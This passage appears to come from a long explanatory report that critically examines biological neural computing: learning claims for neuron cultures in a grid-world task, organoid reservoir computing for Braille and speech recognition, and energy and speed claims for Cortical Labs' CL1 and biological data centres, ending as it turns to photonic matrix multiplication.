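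The main measure of learning is agreement, the share of moves in which the culture chose the correct action for the sensor reading. For example, if the smell is strongest to the left, the correct action is to turn left. Zhou and colleagues put chance agreement at 0.33, since the culture chooses among three actions. The table shows the version with five episodes.

| Group | Ep. 1 | Ep. 2 | Ep. 3 | Ep. 4 | Ep. 5 | Average change per episode |
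|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.53 | +0.033 |
| Top 10% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.42 | +0.016 |
| Bottom 1% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | −0.012 |
| No cells | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | +0.005 |
| Top 1%, with left and right swapped | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 | +0.022 |

The rise from 0.39 to 0.53 looks less like steady learning when all five episodes are considered. Agreement fell to chance in the second episode, was back at its starting level by the fourth, and jumped in the last. The top 1% is also a very small group, and is not the same as the 12 retained settings. The published fractions fit about 14 runs with 28 scored moves each, which would be 154 correct moves out of 392 in the first episode and 207 in the last.

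### Does choosing the best runs inflate the effect?

Selecting the best results inflates the level of performance almost by definition. If none of the 1,296 settings had worked, about 13 would still have beaten the 99th percentile of random play by luck. The second stage guards against this, because a setting that was only lucky in the first should do no better than chance in different cultures. But Zhou and colleagues chose the 12 settings and the top 1% from the second-stage results, so those figures also partly reflect luck.

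Selecting the runs with the highest totals can produce a rising slope without any learning if a culture's behaviour drifts. When luck is spread evenly over the five episodes, selection raises all five equally and leaves the slope unchanged. But suppose agreement starts at 0.33 and moves up or down by 0.05 at random between episodes. On average, one run in 16 rises every time, ends at 0.53 and has the highest total. The runs that fall every time end at 0.13 and have the lowest total.

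Sorting drifting runs by their totals therefore produces a rising top group and a falling bottom group, and the study found both. Drift explains the falling bottom group as well as Zhou and colleagues' interpretation does, which is that those cells were adapting in a way that didn't suit the task. Their significance test doesn't rule out drift, because it compares the top group's slope with the slopes of the bottom group and the controls, and sorting drifting runs would also make the top and bottom groups differ.

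The cultures may still have learned. The repeat with different cultures also showed learning, but the team doesn't report its figures separately, and those matter most. A convincing test would fix the 12 settings in advance, apply them to new cultures, and average the results of every run.

### What the no-cells and shuffled controls show

The no-cells control rules out a purely electrical explanation. Stimulation pulses could have spread through the liquid from the centre of the array to the output electrodes and triggered the right action. This evidently didn't happen, since the output of the empty arrays matched the sensor on only 7–10% of moves.

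The empty arrays scored 0.09, which is so far below the 33% expected from random play that their actions can't have been random. Most likely the decoder kept selecting the same action when it had no spikes to compare, and the agent got stuck. An agent like this is easy to beat, so the gap between 0.09 and 0.53 is a poor measure of what the cells contributed.

Replayed spontaneous activity is a better baseline because it produces varied moves. The best cultures earned 5.6 times as much reward as the replay in the five-episode version and 3.6 times as much in the single long episode. But a recording can't react to the smell, so beating it shows only that the live cells responded to their input, which a relay would also do. The study had no live cultures that played without feedback, or with feedback unrelated to their moves, so it is hard to say that feedback caused any of the improvement.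 DishBrain did include a no-feedback group.

For the shuffled control, Zhou and colleagues reassigned the three output regions to the three actions in recordings of the best runs. One of the six possible assignments is the true one. Average agreement fell slightly under the shuffled assignments, from 0.32 to 0.29, and the team presents this as evidence that performance depended on the correct mapping.

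The shuffled average adds no information, however, because it follows arithmetically from the true result. Whichever region is most active and whatever the sensor reads, exactly two of the six assignments give the correct action, so the six agreement rates always add up to 2. With a true rate of 0.528, the other five must average (2 − 0.528) / 5 = 0.294, which is the reported figure. If the true rate rises, the shuffled average must fall, whether or not the cells learned.

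The individual shuffles are more informative. One swapped left with right but kept "move forward" in place, and its agreement still rose by 0.022 per episode, about two-thirds of the true slope. Zhou and colleagues explain that the learning came mainly from moving forward at the right moments, which this shuffle doesn't change.

Their feedback rule may be the reason. The strength of the smell depends only on the distance to the food, and a turn leaves the agent on the same square. Even a correct turn therefore brought random pulses instead of the predictable signal used as a reward. The cultures received that signal only for moving forward, so the feedback did little to teach them anything else.

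Subtracting the swapped row from the true one gives a rough measure of whether the cultures told left from right. The difference is about 0.06, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.12 over the five episodes. Only the last is higher than the first, so the evidence for better turning comes from a single episode, measured in about 14 runs.

Frequent forward moves also make 0.33 the wrong chance level. Suppose the food is straight ahead 60% of the time and on each side 20% of the time, and the culture moves forward on 60% of its steps and turns each way on 20%, regardless of the sensor reading. Agreement is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, so a culture with a fixed habit would seem to beat chance comfortably. The study reports that the top group's forward moves became better timed, which a fixed habit would not produce, but this result also comes from the selected runs. The proper comparison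 keeps each run's mix of moves and sensor readings and shuffles only their order.

A stronger test would shuffle the assignment of regions to actions before the experiment, so that two cultures earn rewards under different rules. If each culture comes to play by its own rule, drift and habit are unlikely explanations.

### The software rival

Zhou and colleagues compared the cultures with a deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learning program that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The DQN had a single hidden layer of 8 units and the same number of moves as the cultures, and the team tested about 9,500 configurations. The top-performing cultures earned 1.18 times as much reward as the same top percentage of DQNs in the single long episode and 1.25 times as much over five episodes. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures' five-episode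 result.

With up to 1,000 episodes instead of five, the DQN levelled off at about 0.75 of the maximum reward. The cultures were still improving when their five episodes ended, so nobody knows where they would have levelled off.

The comparison is fairer than most in this field, since the team tuned the DQN's settings for the short training run. But the DQN was still a weak baseline, because it learned from each move only once, as the cultures did, whereas DQNs normally store their experience and reuse it many times. The task is also simple enough to solve with three rules: go forward if the smell is ahead, turn left if it is to the left, and otherwise turn right. A table of nine numbers, one for each pairing of sensor reading and action, could hold that strategy, so levelling off at three-quarters of the maximum is not impressive.

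Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out hand-written rules and learners based on such a table, arguing that these don't capture the learning dynamics of biological or artificial networks. That is reasonable for a study of how networks learn, but the simplest program that does the job is the right comparison for deciding whether a culture is useful as a computer.

Comparing only the top scores from each side is fair only if luck affects both equally. If scores vary more between runs of the same setting for living cells than for the DQN, luck raises the cultures' top scores more, and an advantage of 18–25% could shrink considerably in a fair comparison.

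### Learning from fewer moves

The claim behind these comparisons is that the cultures are more sample-efficient, meaning they improve more from the same number of interactions. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), the fullest earlier attempt to measure this, compared human and mouse cultures playing Pong in DishBrain with deep reinforcement learning programs. The cultures did better when the programs had no more practice than the cells could fit into a real session.

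The study used the same system and game as the 2022 experiment, so it is not independent evidence that cultures can learn new kinds of tasks. The result also depends heavily on which program the cultures were compared with. Deep reinforcement learning programs usually start with random weights and need a lot of practice, so a few minutes of Pong puts them at a disadvantage, whereas a program that moves the paddle towards the ball needs no practice.

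A culture that improves with little practice may still stall before it becomes skilled. The Pong cultures also lost most of their progress between sessions. Any practice that a culture has to repeat every day should count against its sample efficiency.

The count of interactions also leaves out the search for settings. The grid-world cultures needed only 150 moves in the final test, but the team spent about 4,000 hours of live play finding out how to stimulate them. The search for the DQN's settings covered 9,500 configurations, but it ran in simulation and used up no cells.

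## Using neural tissue to transform signals for a trained program

A culture may be useful even if it only relays signals and has learned nothing. In reservoir computing, researchers leave the tissue (the reservoir) as it is and train a small program (the readout) to interpret its responses. According to *Optogenetically enhanced physical reservoir computing with in vitro neural networks*, this takes much less computation than training a whole network.

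### From a Braille letter to an answer

In a University of Bristol study, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) used FinalSpark's organoids over the internet to recognize the 26 letters of the Braille alphabet. A journal published the study, *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, in October 2026.

1. A robotic arm slides a soft touch sensor across a letter. Software divides the sensor's output into eight regions, one for each electrode under the organoid, and converts four measurements from each region into the number, strength, length and timing of the pulses.
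2. The electrodes deliver the pulses, and the neurons respond.
3. Software skips the first 10 milliseconds and counts the spikes at each electrode over the next half-second. These eight counts are the feature vector, x.
4. The readout turns the feature vector into a letter.

In its simplest form, the readout is a single matrix multiplication:

$$y = Wx$$

Here y holds one score for each possible answer, and the program picks the answer with the highest score. With eight spike counts and 26 letters, W would have 208 weights. Training changes only W, and no error signal reaches the cells. Liu and colleagues used a support vector machine, another standard classifier, in the same role.

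The tissue can help because a readout that only computes a weighted sum fails at some easy problems. Suppose two electrodes can each deliver a pulse, and the output should be 1 if exactly one of them does and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the two inputs works, because if each pulse alone adds 1, both together add 2. But if one neuron fires only when both pulses arrive, the readout can give that neuron a weight of −2, and two pulses then produce 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. A living network produces many such nonlinear combinations of its inputs without anyone having to design them.

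Tissue also has a short memory, which is useful for speech and other signals that change over time. Asia Research News' *Artificially Cultured Brains Improve Processing of Time Series Data* describes a 2023 study in which cultures of rat neurons retained traces of their input for several hundred milliseconds.

Nonliving material can also serve as a reservoir. *A grapeful discovery* describes using a bead of wine and alginate (a gelling agent) as a reservoir for a simple classification task.

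### Brainoware

In 2023, a team led by Feng Guo at Indiana University Bloomington presented Brainoware, the best-known organoid reservoir. The team used 240 clips of eight people pronouncing Japanese vowels. It converted each clip into electrical pulses, and the readout had to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

*Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, a review, gives an accuracy of about 51% before training and 78% afterwards. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* lists the paper's result as 78.0% ± 5.2%, and Scimex's *Cyborg brain in a dish can do maths*, which carries the publisher's press release, also gives 78%. Maruccia's *Brain organoids show potential for a new generation of bio-computers* gives a final figure of 87%, which is incorrect and may be 78 with the digits swapped.

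Brainoware also predicted the values of a chaotic equation, in which tiny differences at the start soon lead to very different results. It scored 0.82, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Guo explains that in both tasks, ordinary computer hardware handled the input and output, and the team trained the output layer to interpret the organoid's activity.

An accuracy of 78% shows that the organoid's response carried information about the speaker. But the electrical pulses already contained that information, so the score alone can't show whether the organoid made the task easier.

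### Comparing the tissue with no tissue

The decisive test is to train the same kind of readout separately on the raw input, on the output of a simulated random network that receives the same input, and on the tissue's response. If the raw input does as well as the tissue, the task didn't need a reservoir. If the tissue beats the raw input but only matches the simulation, the task needed a reservoir, but a simulated one was enough. The result would suggest that neurons contribute something special only if the tissue beat both. The tissue can help only by rearranging the information in the input so that a simple readout can use it. It can't add information about the input, and its noise destroys some of what is there.

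Liu and colleagues compared how accurately a classifier identified Braille letters from organoid responses and from the raw input, using 1,300 recordings of the letters. With a single organoid, accuracy ranged from 57% to 67% and averaged 61%, while guessing would give under 4%. Combining the responses of three organoids raised accuracy to 83%, but the same classifier reached 82% when it read the stimulation settings directly. So three organoids together roughly preserved the input information, while a single organoid lost much of it.

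The journal's news item, *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026), gives the 61% and the 83% but leaves out the 82%. IBTimes UK's *Scientists Use Living Human Brain Cells To Decode Braille at 83% Accuracy* includes the 82%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that three organoids work better than one because their responses differ in complementary ways. That may be true, but three noisy recordings usually give better results than one even when they come from the same source, because random errors partly cancel out. Presenting each letter three times to a single organoid, and giving the readout all 24 counts, would distinguish between the two explanations.

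The case for the organoids therefore rests on a noise test, in which software damaged half of the channels:

| Damage to the selected channels | Three organoids | Stimulation settings only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 82% |
| Random errors on a bell curve | 83% | 55% |
| Random errors spread evenly over a range | 82% | 67% |
| Some values set to zero | 72% | 59% |
| Some values tripled | 68% | 65% |

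The organoids received only clean stimulation, and the software corrupted their spike counts afterward. In the other column, it corrupted the stimulation settings themselves. The organoids' large apparent advantage therefore shows that the spike counts remain more usable after corruption than the settings do. It doesn't show that tissue can pick out a letter from a noisy signal, although the news item implies this by describing noise in the "Braille letter signals".

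The organoids may still have made losing a few electrodes matter less, if each electrode's count depends on the whole letter and not just on one region of the sensor. Randomly mixing the inputs in software could have the same effect, but the study had no simulated reservoir to check this. A fair noise test would include a simulated reservoir and damage the stimulation before it reaches the tissue.

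### Living and simulated reservoirs

In *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing*, Ciampi, Iannello and colleagues (2026) compared living neurons with a simulated network, which the Braille study had not done. They grew flat cultures of mouse neurons on arrays with 4,096 electrodes and drew simple shapes by stimulating some of the electrodes. The simulated network had 4,096 units with random connections and added noise.

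| Task | Living culture | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| Four single points | 98% | 82% |
| Four bars at different angles | 92% | 98% |
| Ten digits, shaped as on a digital clock | About 71% | Similar |

The culture's higher score on the single points is a minor achievement. Ciampi and colleagues think the simulation did badly because its noise fell directly on the few locations that carried the signal. They didn't test the raw input, but in these three tasks each shape used the same electrodes every time, so a readout given the list of active electrodes would never be wrong. The culture could at best match that score.

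The fourth task used 200 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy averaged only about 35%, compared with about 10% for guessing, and the culture matched the simulation on some digits but not others.

The readout was most accurate on the clock digits when it counted spikes for only 5 milliseconds after the stimulation, and on the handwritten digits when it counted for 10. That is just long enough for a signal to cross one or two synapses. Accuracy fell once the activity had spread further through the network. Researchers usually use a reservoir for the complex activity of the whole network, but here that activity mostly reduced accuracy. It might be more useful for speech, where the readout needs information about earlier sounds.

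With up to 4,096 spike counts and ten digits, the readout W can have as many as 40,960 weights, enough to memorize a few hundred responses, so Ciampi and colleagues tested it only on responses left out of training. They also presented the shapes in random order. If all the zeros had come first and all the nines last, a slow drift in the culture would have let the readout distinguish the digits by when they were recorded.

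Cortical Labs has reported much higher scores on MNIST. Its researchers Loeffler, Habibollahi and colleagues used tiny channels to divide cultures of human neurons into connected modules, so that cells were in close contact with their neighbours but had fewer links to the rest. *Biological reservoir computing using modular human iPSC-derived neuronal networks* reports a maximum of 88% for modular cultures that combined hippocampal and cortical neurons, well above the scores for unstructured flat cultures and organoids. The median for highly active modular cultures was 69–75%.

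The two teams encoded the images differently, so these figures don't show that the modular cultures are twice as good as the Pisa group's. The Cortical Labs encoder reduced each image to 16 channels over five time steps, or 80 values, and the readout was a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Accuracy stayed at chance with shuffled responses and with a test chip, so the information came from the cells' activity. The cells made the digits easier to recognize only if the logistic regression classifies their responses more accurately than it classifies the 80 values directly.

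### Keeping a readout working

A trained readout stays accurate only if the tissue keeps responding in the same way, and the tissue's responses change over time. When Ciampi and colleagues trained a readout on the clock digits on one day and kept it fixed, its accuracy fell from about 72% to 46% on the second day of testing and 37% on the third. Fresh readouts trained on those days still reached 73% and 69%. The cultures still carried about as much information about the digits, but it had moved to different electrodes.

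Kim, Dou and colleagues (*Computing with Living Neurons*, 2026) found that a readout can fail within hours. They grew mouse motor neurons that respond to blue light, so they could stimulate the cells without disturbing the electrical recording. Each input was a pattern of one to ten flashes in just under a second, and the readout had to identify the pattern from 128 recording channels. A program that counted the flashes would always be right, so the task tests how reliably the cells pass on a signal.

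The team trained each readout for an hour on 3,600 inputs, then left it unchanged for 12 hours of tests. The best type of culture, which was also the most common, averaged about 80% accuracy early on. After one or two hours, accuracy began to fall as the responses to different patterns became harder to tell apart.

Kim and colleagues slowed this decline by adding a faint background light that brightened and dimmed once a second, in time with the inputs. Neurons in these cultures tend to fire in bursts at irregular intervals, and the light kept the bursts in step with the flashes. The team calls this "chaos control". It kept accuracy above 60% for about six hours, 3.5 times as long as without the light. After that, the cultures gradually stopped responding to rapid flashes, which the background light couldn't fix.

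The same team also moved readouts between cultures. Normally a readout trained on one culture is useless on another, because the same input produces spikes at different electrodes. Kim and colleagues recorded a new culture's responses to a small set of inputs and used them to estimate how its activity corresponded to that of a well-trained "expert" culture. If a matrix A converts the new culture's responses into the expert's, the new culture can use this readout:

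$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{expert}}\,A$$

For example, if electrode 1 in the new culture behaves like electrode 2 in the expert and vice versa, A swaps the two. In practice, the team matched overall activity patterns and then kept training the readout it had transferred. Within about ten minutes, the transferred readout beat the best accuracy that a readout trained from scratch reached, and after an hour it was about 20% ahead. The experts came from the best performers, and each had the same type of spontaneous activity as the new culture, so the method may not work as well for cultures that differ more.

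Kim and colleagues call this "Knowledge Transplant". The knowledge is in the readout, a table of numbers on an ordinary computer, and nothing passes from one set of cells to the other. Because the readout can be kept after the cells die and used with new ones after some adjustment, a reservoir is less of a "mortal computer" than a culture that learns through its own synapses.

### What would show that the tissue had learned

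As with Doom, a high score doesn't show that the tissue learned, because the trained software could account for it. *From Neural Activity to Computation* (2025), the Pisa group's earlier digit study, states that cultures can serve as reservoirs even when learning mechanisms are not considered. Liu told the journal that the Braille experiment had not demonstrated learning or long-term changes in the organoids.

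Headlines often describe neural tissue as trained when the training is applied to the program that reads its signals. Technology Networks' *Researchers Train Living Brain Cells To Perform a Pattern Learning Task* covers a 2026 experiment at Tohoku University in which cultures of rat neurons helped to produce sine waves and a chaotic curve. The researchers trained the readout program, continuously correcting its errors while the system ran. They still want to make the signals more stable once training stops, so the ongoing corrections may account for much of the system's performance.

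However, living reservoirs can change by themselves. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* notes that stimulation can reorganize a culture's connections and improve its performance even without feedback. Brainoware's rise from 51% to 78% may be partly due to such a change. The review that gives those figures also describes changes in functional connectivity (which parts of the tissue tend to be active together).

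To test whether the tissue itself learns, researchers could freeze a trained readout, keep stimulating the tissue and see whether the score rises. But a frozen readout might miss learning that moved the information to other electrodes, so they should also train a fresh readout before and after the stimulation, using the same amount of data each time. Both tests would need a control culture that received the same number of pulses in unrelated patterns, because the Pisa cultures changed considerably from day to day without learning anything.

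A lasting change would be even stronger evidence. Maruccia cites Lena Smirnova of Johns Hopkins University, who pointed out that the Brainoware study didn't show whether an organoid could store information over the long term or learn more than one task. To test long-term storage, researchers could leave the organoid alone for a day after training, then check whether its responses still separate the speakers better than those of an organoid never exposed to their speech.

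## Checking energy and speed claims for living neurons

Neural tissue attracts money and press coverage largely because people expect it to save electricity. Agarwal (2025), in the National Geographic article *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*, credits Johns Hopkins University research with the idea that biocomputing could cut AI's energy use by "1 million to 10 billion times". That research is *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, a 2023 paper by Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues. Its figures compare a whole human brain with a supercomputer and don't include measurements of any organoid.

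### Where the million and the ten billion come from

The million is a ratio of two power figures. The supercomputer Frontier draws 21 megawatts and performs about 1.1 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations) per second. Smirnova and colleagues assume the brain runs at about the same speed on 20 watts, and 21 million divided by 20 is roughly a million. FinalSpark also claims a million-fold saving, according to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*. Guo, of the Brainoware study, told Scientific American that matching the brain in silicon would take at least a million times as much power.

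The ten-billion figure also includes a claim about learning. People need about 10 examples to learn to judge whether two things are the same or different, while in 2018 a machine still failed after 10 million. Smirnova and colleagues treat this as another factor of more than a million and say that the two advantages multiply. But a million times a million is a trillion, not ten billion. They don't show the calculation, but they also mention training clusters that draw a million watts and a human body that uses 100. Multiplying that ratio, 10,000, by a million gives ten billion.

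The brain's speed is the weakest premise. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ would probably be enough, but stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus. The choice of computer also matters, because Frontier's speed comes from a test that uses 64-bit numbers, which AI doesn't need. The 100-megawatt Rubin site described earlier performs about 30 times as many operations per watt, using 16-bit numbers.

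| Computing rate that matches a brain | Brain's advantage over Frontier | Brain's advantage over the Rubin site, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOPs per second | 10 | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁵ | 950 | 31 |
| 10¹⁷ | 95,000 | 3,100 |
| 10¹⁸, as Smirnova and colleagues assume | 950,000 | 31,000 |

So the brain's advantage over current hardware could be anywhere from none to a factor of tens of thousands. A factor of about 30 seems a reasonable central guess, but even that applies only to a healthy adult brain.

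The learning factor is even less reliable. An adult who learns a new task from 10 examples has already spent years looking at objects, unlike a culture in a dish. Smirnova and colleagues also give a counterexample, estimating that training AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, took about 4 × 10¹⁰ joules, roughly what an active adult's body uses in ten years. If a person needs ten years of practice to become a professional, then the person and AlphaGo used about the same amount of energy.

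Smirnova and colleagues warn that growing cells in a laboratory has a very different energy footprint from a human body, and that their comparisons are only illustrative. The National Geographic article omits this warning.

### What a CL1 draws

Zhou and colleagues published the best power measurements of a working machine, with 96,186 readings from 67 CL1 units over two days of normal use in Cortical Labs' cloud service. The median was 22.7 watts, and 98% fell between 10.6 and 25.5 watts. A CL1 has about 200,000 neurons and uses slightly more power than a human brain, which has about 86 billion.

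A CL1 uses 22.7 watts for 200,000 neurons, or 114 microwatts per neuron. A human brain uses 20 watts for 86 billion neurons, or 0.23 nanowatts per neuron, so the CL1 uses about 490,000 times as much power per neuron. A fruit fly's brain is closer to the CL1 in neuron count. DARPA, the US military's research agency, estimates that it has about 140,000 neurons and uses less than 6 milliwatt-hours a day.

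| System | Neurons | Power | Power per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 86 billion | 20 W | 0.23 nW |
| Fruit fly brain | 140,000 | Under 0.25 mW | Under 1.8 nW |
| CL1 with a typical culture | 200,000 | 22.7 W | 114,000 nW |
| CL1 filled to its stated capacity | 800,000 | 22.7 W | 28,000 nW |

The cultured neurons probably use very little of the CL1's power. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates. If cultured human neurons are similar, 200,000 of them need about 46 microwatts, or two millionths of what the CL1 draws. Almost all the rest goes to pumps, gas mixing, temperature control and electronics. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* repeats a claim that the CL1 uses less energy than a calculator.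 That is wrong for the machine as a whole, though it could be true of the cells alone.

Much of this overhead could in principle serve more cells. A pump or a heater doesn't need 1,000 times the power to support 1,000 times the neurons, so the factor of 490,000 describes today's product and isn't a limit set by biology. But to match the brain's power per neuron at 22.7 watts, a CL1 would have to hold about 98 billion neurons, more than a human brain has. Putting units in a shared rack hasn't lowered the power per unit so far. Cosmos reported 850 to 1,000 watts for a rack of 30, or 28 to 33 watts per unit, which is more than the median for a single unit.

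Comparisons with GPUs also need checking. Capital Brief's *Cortical Labs launches first human brain cell data centre* compares 30 watts for a CL1 with "up to 6,000 watts" for a GPU. NVIDIA's B200 uses only about 1,800 watts, even counting its share of the server's power. Zhou and colleagues cite 579 to 641 watts for a whole GPU workstation. All of these machines do far more arithmetic than a culture, so watts alone are a poor measure of efficiency.

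### What the power figures leave out

The 22.7-watt figure covers a culture that is already mature. It leaves out the months of growing the cells, which require incubators, liquid nitrogen and a sterile workspace. It also leaves out the nutrients, the labour and the eventual replacement culture.

The 20-watt figure for the brain is also incomplete. A brain can't work without a heart, lungs and gut, and the whole body uses about 100 watts. Using that figure would shrink the gap per neuron from a factor of 490,000 to about 98,000. The 20-watt figure also leaves out the years of food and schooling that go into an adult brain.

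Electricity is a trivial part of a CL1's cost. Running one for six months at 22.7 watts uses about 99 kilowatt-hours, which costs around $15 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the unit sells for about $35,000. Labour and the lifespan of the cells are better places to look for savings in neural computing.

### Six to twelve seconds per move

With the best grid-world settings, each move took four ticks of stimulation, of half a second or one second each, plus feedback for twice that time:

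$$t_{\text{move}} = \frac{\text{ticks per move}}{\text{ticks per second}} \times (1 + 2)$$

At two ticks a second, a move takes 4/2 × 3 = 6 seconds, and at one tick a second it takes 12. At 22.7 watts, each move uses 136 to 272 joules. The 150 moves of a full test take 15 to 30 minutes, not counting rests.

Neurons can respond much faster than this. The organoids that balanced a pole received new input every 200 or 300 milliseconds, and the Pisa group read its cultures 5 milliseconds after a pulse. The grid-world cultures were slow mainly because the encoder expressed each input as a pulse rate. At 4 pulses a second, the slowest rate in the winning settings, delivering enough pulses to tell one rate from another takes a while. Zhou and colleagues tried settings that would have cut the time per move to 1.5 seconds, but none were among the final 12.

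### Why parallel tissue doesn't help yet

All the neurons in a culture work at once, as supporters often point out, but the time for a task also includes getting the data in and the answer out. In the grid world, software fixes the length of the stimulation and the feedback, so a move would still take 6 to 12 seconds even if the neurons did their part instantly.

The connection also carries little data. Even on the generous assumption that each of the CL1's 59 electrodes could carry one yes-or-no signal every millisecond, the total would be 59,000 bits a second, or about 7 kilobytes. A Rubin GPU reads 19.2 terabytes a second from its memory. The grid task used far less of the connection than this assumption allows. Each move conveyed one of three sensor readings and returned one of three actions, which is about 1.6 bits each way every 6 to 12 seconds.

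Thousands of neurons near an electrode may each be doing something different, but the electrode picks up only a few of them or a blend of their signals. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of computing with physical materials, lists this bottleneck among the main engineering constraints on living tissue, along with life support that offsets the tissue's energy advantage. More electrodes would help, but ordinary electronics would use more power to process the extra data.

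A narrow connection would matter less for a problem that is short to state but takes a lot of work to solve, such as a hard puzzle, because the tissue could do most of the computation internally. Nobody has shown a culture doing this.

### The biological data centres

Cortical Labs has installed CL1s at two sites that it calls biological data centres. Each power figure below is the number of units times the measured median power per unit, so it excludes cooling and shared equipment.

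| Site | Units | Neurons, at 200,000 per unit | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 120 | 24 million | 2.7 kW |
| Singapore prototype | 20 | 4 million | 0.45 kW |
| Singapore, as planned | About 1,000 | 200 million | 23 kW |

A single server with eight B200 GPUs is rated at about five times the power of the entire Melbourne site. These are small research facilities. The Melbourne site's purpose is to test performance, reliability and ways of operating, according to Technology Decisions' *Cortical Labs launches biological data centre in Melbourne*. DataCentreNews UK reports that the site is fully running and has remote users. Cortical Labs told Information Age that biocomputing is "not meant to replace traditional silicon" (*This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*).

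The partners make bolder claims for the Singapore rack. NUS Medicine (2026), the university medical school that hosts it, calls the rack a way to scale AI capacity "with significantly lower power intensity". The school also hopes to use it for drug discovery and research on brain disease. The Next Web points out that the announcement had no benchmark and no figure for work done per watt. Without such a figure, a low power draw may only mean that the machine is small. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the technology as years or decades away from challenging mainstream computing.

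Some coverage instead overstated the CL1's power use. The Next Web first reported 850 to 1,000 watts for each CL1, a figure that Data Center Dynamics had published. The Next Web later corrected this because the figure applies to a full rack. A figure of 20 kilowatts for the Singapore prototype probably comes from the same error.

### Energy per useful result

Supporters of neural computing have a good reply to much of this. They argue that hardware should be judged by the energy it needs to get a useful result, including the energy spent on learning, rather than by operations per watt. Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, and Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody understands what neurons compute well enough to convert it into FLOPs. Kagan concedes that a pocket calculator is better at long division. Supporters expect living networks to do well when learning is counted because they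 learn from fewer examples. Hon Weng Chong, who runs Cortical Labs, thinks the best uses are where data is scarce.

DARPA's *Organoid Cytomorphic Intelligence Resulting from Convergent Understanding and Information Transfer (O-Circuit)* (2026), a $36 million call for research proposals, makes a similar case for military use. Soldiers and drones often have little power and no link to a data centre, and training an AI model takes a lot of energy. A small biological processor that learns on the spot could be valuable there even if it is useless for running a chatbot.

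Energy per result is the right measure, but the cultures don't yet do well on it. In the grid world, a CL1 used between 20,000 and 41,000 joules over 150 moves. The DQN program it was compared with has about 32 weights and takes roughly 200 operations to learn from a move. Training it for 1,000 episodes of 30 moves, which is 200 times the cultures' practice, would take about 6 million operations. Even with slow software that ran only a million operations a second, a 25-watt computer would finish in six seconds and use 150 joules. The cultures learned from fewer moves but used more than 100 times as much energy.

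The result could flip if practice itself were expensive. Suppose each attempt also costs C joules in the outside world, for example to move a robot arm. The program needed at least four times as much practice to match the cultures, so compare 150 attempts with 600 and ignore the program's own tiny energy use:

$$150 \times (136 + C) = 600 \times C$$

The two sides are equal at about 45 joules per attempt, or 91 with the slower setting. A 100-watt robot uses that much in under a second, so a culture could plausibly use less energy overall on some physical tasks. The case is still weak because the fourfold advantage comes from selected runs, and the robot would have to wait, powered on, for 6 to 12 seconds per move.

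Learning also has to last, because users must repeat any training that fades, as it did in the Pong and pole-balancing experiments. Spichak quotes Thomas Hartung of Johns Hopkins, one of the researchers behind the organoid intelligence paper, who expects that a biocomputer may need several years of training, as people do, and that this will limit its uses. Searching for workable settings also uses energy. At the median power, 4,000 hours of play uses about 91 kilowatt-hours, thousands of times the energy of one successful test.

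DARPA's programme should produce better evidence. In its first phase, a culture has to score 2,200 in a game like Ms. Pac-Man, played at normal speed, and retain the skill after 24 hours without training. Random play scores about 310 and an average person about 16,000. The energy target is 10 milliwatt-hours a day, but DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2026) explains that the target covers only the nutrients the cells consume. A CL1's cells could therefore meet it even though the whole device uses about 545 watt-hours a day, some 54,000 times the target. Teams also have to report the power used by incubators, electrode arrays and other support equipment, but DARPA sets no limit on that power. Combining those reports with the game scores would allow a proper calculation of energy per useful result.

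## Multiplying matrices with light

A photonic processor's function is more predictable than a neural culture's. Its designers build matrix multiplication into the path of the light, so nobody has to test whether the processor has learned to multiply. The hard parts are getting an accurate answer and moving numbers in and out fast enough.

### Brightness, phase and interference

The simplest optical multiplier represents numbers as brightness. If full brightness stands for 1, a beam at 60% stands for 0.6. A modulator lets through an adjustable share of the light, so one set to 50% dims the beam to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A photodetector produces an electric current in proportion to the light that hits it, so when two beams land on the same detector, the current represents their sum.

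Brightness can't be negative, but many weights are. One solution is to do two calculations and subtract one result from the other electronically.

Another way to represent negative numbers is to use a light wave's phase (its position in the cycle) along with its amplitude (its height). Shifting a wave by half a cycle puts its crests where its troughs were, which works as a minus sign. Where two waves meet, their amplitudes add if they are in step and subtract if they are half a cycle apart. This effect, called interference, adds positive and negative numbers before the light reaches a detector.

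The detector that reads the output measures only brightness, which is the square of the amplitude, so it cannot distinguish +0.5 from −0.5. To recover the sign, the machine has to mix the result with a reference beam, and *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) lists the extra circuitry as a drawback.

### A grid of modulators

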